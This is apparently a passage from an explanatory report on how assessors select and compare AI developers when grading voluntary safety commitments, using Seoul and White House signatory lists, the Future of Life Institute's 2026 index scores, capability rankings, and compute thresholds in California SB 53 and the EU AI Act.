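xAI seems to have gone backwards, but its 2025 status came from its own survey response, and in 2026 it did not respond. The framework that the institute cites for it in 2026 dates from August 2025, before either description. xAI may have stopped doing some of what it promised, or it may only have stopped answering questions. Meta's apparent improvement is also uncertain, because its 2026 status matches what it told the institute about itself.

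Even when a company answers clearly, the institute's table may list a different status. Google DeepMind told the institute in 2026 that it had fully implemented its framework, but the table lists implementation as in progress. Anyone using these descriptions should check them against the survey answers, which the institute publishes.

### Which comparisons are still sound?

Comparing a company with its own earlier record avoids many of these problems, because its home country and role in the industry seldom change. The assessor has to use the same criteria and kinds of evidence each time. Stelling and colleagues say they will keep their method fixed for this purpose, but SaferAI's 2024 ratings can't serve as a starting point because they drew on a wider range of documents. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two. As xAI's case shows, a company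 can still appear to get worse when it has only become less open. The safest method is to compare two versions of a published framework, since both texts are available in full.

Companies in the same role can also be compared, preferably if they signed at the same time and are based in the same country. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI meet these conditions for both the White House and the Seoul commitments. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 White House indicators and Meta met 20. Neither timing nor country can explain that difference, although openness could. Few other signatories can be matched this closely.

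Assessors can soundly compare the most companies by checking a single promise that has a yes-or-no answer and can't be kept in secret. All 20 Seoul signatories promised to publish a framework, so a company that has published nothing has not done what it promised. An assessor might excuse MiniMax and 01.AI for missing a deadline that was only days away when they signed, but they have now had almost two years. This comparison sorts companies into two groups rather than ranking them, which is enough for a reader who wants to know who kept this promise.

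Other yes-or-no questions don't work as well. For example, by the end of 2024 only Anthropic had said publicly that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, so a table of which companies have one would mostly show which companies talk about their security.

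## What does a sample of signatories miss, and what other rules could choose the companies?

A sample of signatories leaves out every developer that made no promise, however capable its models are. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, so an assessment of either list's signatories would not cover them. An assessor can include such developers by choosing companies based on how capable their models are, whether they meet a legal threshold, or what kind of work they do, though these rules leave out other companies.

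### How an assessment can make signing costly

Neither Mistral AI nor DeepSeek has published a safety framework, but only Mistral has broken a promise by not doing so, which it made at Seoul. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among the signatories that failed to publish one, and mention DeepSeek and Alibaba only in passing.

If assessors look only at signatories, a company that isn't sure it will meet the commitments is safest not signing, because it then won't be assessed. A signatory that publishes a weak framework may come last in a ranking, as Cohere did, and critics can accuse one that publishes nothing of breaking its word.

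*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes the Seoul commitments as pledges by "self-selected participants". A company that breaks one risks little more than its reputation, and some of the bad publicity comes from outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that if only some developers take part in audits, the responsible ones will bear the costs and the public will remain exposed to risks from the least responsible ones.

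It is unclear how much this discourages companies from signing. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The prospect of evaluation could push a signatory to do better, but it could also persuade a cautious company not to sign. So far companies have kept signing. Six signed the White House accord and nine the Paris Call in the autumn of 2026, after several critical assessments had appeared. Signing brings good publicity immediately, while a bad score may come a year or more later, so the deterrent is probably weak for large companies.

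### Can an assessor mark down a company for not signing?

One reply is that an assessor can grade a refusal to sign, since it is as public as a signature. The Future of Life Institute does this in its July 2026 index, where signing at Seoul is one of 37 indicators and the entries for DeepSeek and Alibaba read "Not Signed". Both companies are still assessed and can lose marks, which removes most of the advantage of not signing.

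The penalty is small, however. The institute averages its grades for six domains equally, and the Seoul indicator is one of ten in the domain on information sharing. Reviewers choose their own weights within a domain. If they weighted the ten indicators equally, going from the lowest possible mark to the highest on this one would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score:

4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.07

That would not have raised DeepSeek's or Alibaba's grade. Reviewers also gave companies without a safety framework a little credit in another domain for signing safety commitments, although one reviewer called those commitments "generic".

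A company that did not sign the Seoul commitments may not have refused to. The institute makes this distinction for the EU code, recording that Meta "declined to sign" but that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have "no public stance". For the G7 reporting framework, it notes that the three Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country. It makes no such distinction for Seoul, and it is unclear whether anyone invited DeepSeek or Alibaba. DeepSeek was little known outside China in May 2024, though it could have asked to join later.

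Both companies did sign China's AI Safety Commitments, so they don't oppose all voluntary promises. An assessor who reads only English could easily miss this. Rost left Chinese AI governance out of a comparison of six oversight arrangements because assessing it fairly would have required Chinese regulatory texts that Rost couldn't read.

Grading refusals also requires the assessor to decide that signing was the right choice. That is fairly easy to defend for the Seoul commitments, but another of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 open letter that the institute itself organised. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could take safety seriously and still think the ban is a bad idea. Z.ai's chief executive signed the letter, but nobody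 in the leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did.

A simpler approach is to ask every company whether it has done what the signatories promised. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral get the same result, because none of them has published a framework. The assessor can note separately that only Mistral had promised one. Companies gain nothing in the main score by refusing to sign, and the assessor doesn't accuse a company of breaking a promise it never made. This approach works only when outsiders can check whether a company has done what was promised.

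### Choosing companies by capability

The institute chose its nine companies mainly by how capable their models were. It looked for developers that had released the most capable models available, or had once done so and were still investing in new ones. It measured capability using the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and aimed to keep companies that had met its other criteria for the previous edition.

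These criteria left room for judgement. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten in April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in advanced research. DeepSeek released a new model, V4, after the selection had closed. By following the ranking strictly, the institute would have dropped the company just before its position might have changed.

A panel of seven experts graded the nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The table gives each company's overall grade and shows which of the nine appear on the other lists.

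| Company | Grade | Score | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Signed the White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as Google |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | No |
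| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No | No |
| Mistral AI | F | 0.33 | Yes | No | No |

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one line of its text but a C in its tables, and Axios also reported a C. The C fits OpenAI's score, since a C+ corresponds to 2.3.

### How much do the lists overlap?

The nine companies in the index include seven of the 20 Seoul signatories, four of the 16 White House signatories, and five of the 12 companies with published frameworks. The index therefore leaves out most signatories of each set of commitments.

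The institute's scores can also show how much a selection rule affects a result. The next table uses the same scores but counts only the companies that each rule would have selected.

| Companies counted | Number | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 9 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| Those that signed at Seoul | 7 | 1.45 | 1.32 |
| Those that signed at Seoul and published a framework | 5 | 1.78 | 2.01 |
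| Those that signed the White House commitments | 4 | 2.07 | 2.15 |

The four White House signatories are the top four companies in the index, so an assessor who started from that list would have missed the five weakest. The median grade would have risen from a D- to a C without any company changing what it does.

This supports the suspicion that signatories look better than leading developers as a whole, but signing may not be the reason. The top four are all large American developers that publish a lot about their work. The index also gives credit for signing commitments and publishing frameworks, so part of the pattern comes from how it scores companies.

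Among the lower-scoring companies, whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is a poor guide to its grade. Z.ai signed and Alibaba didn't, but their scores differ by 0.01. Two signatories, xAI and Mistral, scored below Alibaba, and Mistral also scored below DeepSeek.

How Mistral's record looks also depends on the rule used to choose the companies. An assessment of the White House signatories leaves it out, as does the ranking by Stelling and colleagues, while a count of all the Seoul signatories includes it as a company that broke its promise to publish a safety framework. Mistral came last in the index, partly because of weak results on safety tests and because, in the institute's view, its leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI. The institute's reviewers graded Mistral on SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks, so a company without a framework can still be included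 in such a comparison.

### What a capability ranking leaves out

The institute's rule excludes Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which strongly influence how people use AI. It also excludes smaller developers such as G42, whose framework Stelling and colleagues ranked third of 12, so a reader looking for good provisions to copy would miss G42's.

Arena is also a limited measure of capability because its users vote for the answers they prefer, and a model can be popular without being especially good at tasks such as finding security flaws. A public leaderboard can also rank only models that the public can use. The institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that developers have begun restricting models they consider too dangerous for general release. A company that withheld its best models could fall in the rankings while the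 risks from its work increased.

The regional requirement is probably why the index includes Mistral, its only European company, since the previous edition had none. The Future of Life Institute reports as a key finding that Europe leads in AI regulation while its top AI company "scored dead last on safety". Mistral did score last, but one company can't support a conclusion about European developers. The institute also reports that the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe, which it couldn't have found without a European company in the sample.

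Adding Mistral also makes the industry's decline look steeper. The eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition had a mean score of 1.56, and the nine in July 2026 had a mean of 1.27, a fall of 0.28 before rounding. The mean for the original eight fell only to 1.39, so adding Mistral accounts for about two-fifths of the drop. The institute also added two indicators and one reviewer, so the rest of the drop may not be due entirely to changes in the companies' conduct.

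### Choosing companies by legal threshold

An assessor could instead include every company that a particular law covers. Neither the companies nor the assessor would then decide which companies are included, because the legislature has already defined whom the law covers.

California's SB 53 chooses companies by computing power and revenue. The law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and improved with another 3 × 10^25 qualifies, because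 the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If its revenue in the previous calendar year was over $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and must publish and follow a safety framework. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company can't avoid this duty. A start-up with the same model and $200 million in revenue would have lighter duties. An assessor who wants to include it should select all frontier developers, not just the large ones.

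The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a threshold that is a tenth of California's. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the most serious dangers, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed this threshold but would not count as a frontier model in California. The presumption doesn't depend on the company's revenue. A company can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. The Commission can also change the threshold.

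Outsiders may struggle to apply either threshold because developers often keep their training figures secret. SB 53 does not provide a public list of the companies it covers, so an assessor would have to rely on estimates or on companies' own statements that they are covered. The EU Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could give assessors a sample without guesswork.

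Computing power is also only a proxy for what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues explain that legislators like such proxies because they are easier to administer and let companies predict whether a law will apply to them. But a proxy can become outdated. Early rules focused on the first stage of training, and developers now get more of their improvements from reinforcement learning and letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. SB 53 counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning but not what a finished model uses to answer. An efficient developer could therefore build a very capable model and remain below the threshold.

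California's legislators expected to revise the definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the department must consider, among other things, whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The legislators also acknowledged that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and could need further legislation.

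### Choosing companies by what they do

Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that independent auditors with access to confidential information should examine the developers of frontier AI. Under their proposal, companies are chosen by what they do as well as by how capable their AI is. A company counts as a developer if it trains models or significantly extends the capabilities of existing ones, by training them further or adding major features such as the ability to use software tools. The proposal excludes companies that only deploy or integrate other developers' systems.

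The focus is on developers because they control a model's basic capabilities, so a safety improvement they make benefits every product built on that model. An audit of a company that uses another company's model would be fully credible only if someone had also audited that model.

Under this rule, Palantir would probably drop out of a sample drawn from the White House list, because it mainly builds on other companies' models. A start-up that turned another developer's model into a far more capable agent could be included, even if it had signed no commitments and trained no models. Assessors would have to decide how much a company must add before it has "significantly" extended a model, and they might disagree.

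The proposal is also less useful for several of the companies missing from a list of signatories, because it mainly concerns models whose weights the developer keeps private. DeepSeek and Alibaba release the weights of many of their models, and Brundage and colleagues say that only part of their approach applies to open-weight models.

Self-selection can also occur after an assessor has chosen the companies, because some may refuse to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute can grade DeepSeek without the company's consent because the institute relies largely on public evidence, but an auditor who needs staff interviews and internal records depends on the company to provide them. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers now take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms. They know of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. To encourage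 wider participation, they suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems and that insurers use them when setting the terms of cover.

### Comparing the rules

| Selection rule | Whom it includes | Who controls entry | How stable it is | Which question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Companies that made the promise, whatever they build | The company, and the government that invites it | Fairly stable, though governments add names | Did the companies keep their promise? |
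| Signatories with a published framework | Companies that signed and published | The company, which has to sign and then publish | Grows as more companies publish | How good are the published frameworks? |
| Capability | Developers of the most capable models | The assessor, who chooses the ranking and the cut-off | Changes as new models appear | How safely do the leading developers work? |
| Legal threshold | Companies whose training, and sometimes revenue, is large enough | The legislature or regulator | The definition is stable, but more companies may meet it as training grows | Do companies obey the law? |
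| Function | Companies that train models or significantly extend them | The assessor, though an audit also needs the company's cooperation | Changes when a company starts or stops developing models | Do the companies that control what models can do manage the risks? |

Choosing companies by how capable their models are suits most readers who want to know about the industry's safety, since the companies with the strongest models can probably do the most damage. But finding out whether governments were right to trust voluntary commitments requires assessing every signatory, including companies whose models few people use.

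### Combining rules

An assessor can require companies to meet several conditions or just one of several. California's main duties apply only to companies with both a large training run and high revenue, which keeps the group small. The Future of Life Institute includes companies based on either their current models or their past models combined with continued investment, which makes the group larger.

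Combining signature with capability changes the answer to a simple question about frameworks:

- Of the 20 companies that signed at Seoul, 12 have published a framework, or 60%.
- Of the seven signatories in the institute's index, five have, or 71%.
- Of all nine companies in the index, five have, or 56%.

All three figures are correct. The first measures whether signatories kept their promise, the second whether the leading signatories did, and the third how common frameworks are among leading developers. Quoting the second as a finding about leading developers in general would leave out DeepSeek and Alibaba.

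An assessor can also add the two companies to the Seoul list, making 22. Twelve of the 22 have published a framework. Of the other ten, eight had promised to publish one and two hadn't. This approach keeps the small signatories in the sample and shows readers what the major non-signatories do, without treating all ten missing frameworks as broken promises.

Another rule could vary the depth of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues recommend a basic level of audit for frontier AI in general and a more demanding one for the companies closest to the state of the art. They also suggest using several thresholds and including any company that meets at least one. One threshold could be for general capability and others for particular dangers, which would bring in companies that make specialised biology models.

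Each added condition, however, gives an assessor another way to let in or keep out a particular company. Assessors can help guard against this by publishing the rule before grading anyone and reporting how much the borderline cases affect the results. In the institute's index, leaving out DeepSeek would raise the median score from 0.88 (D-) to 1.10 (D).
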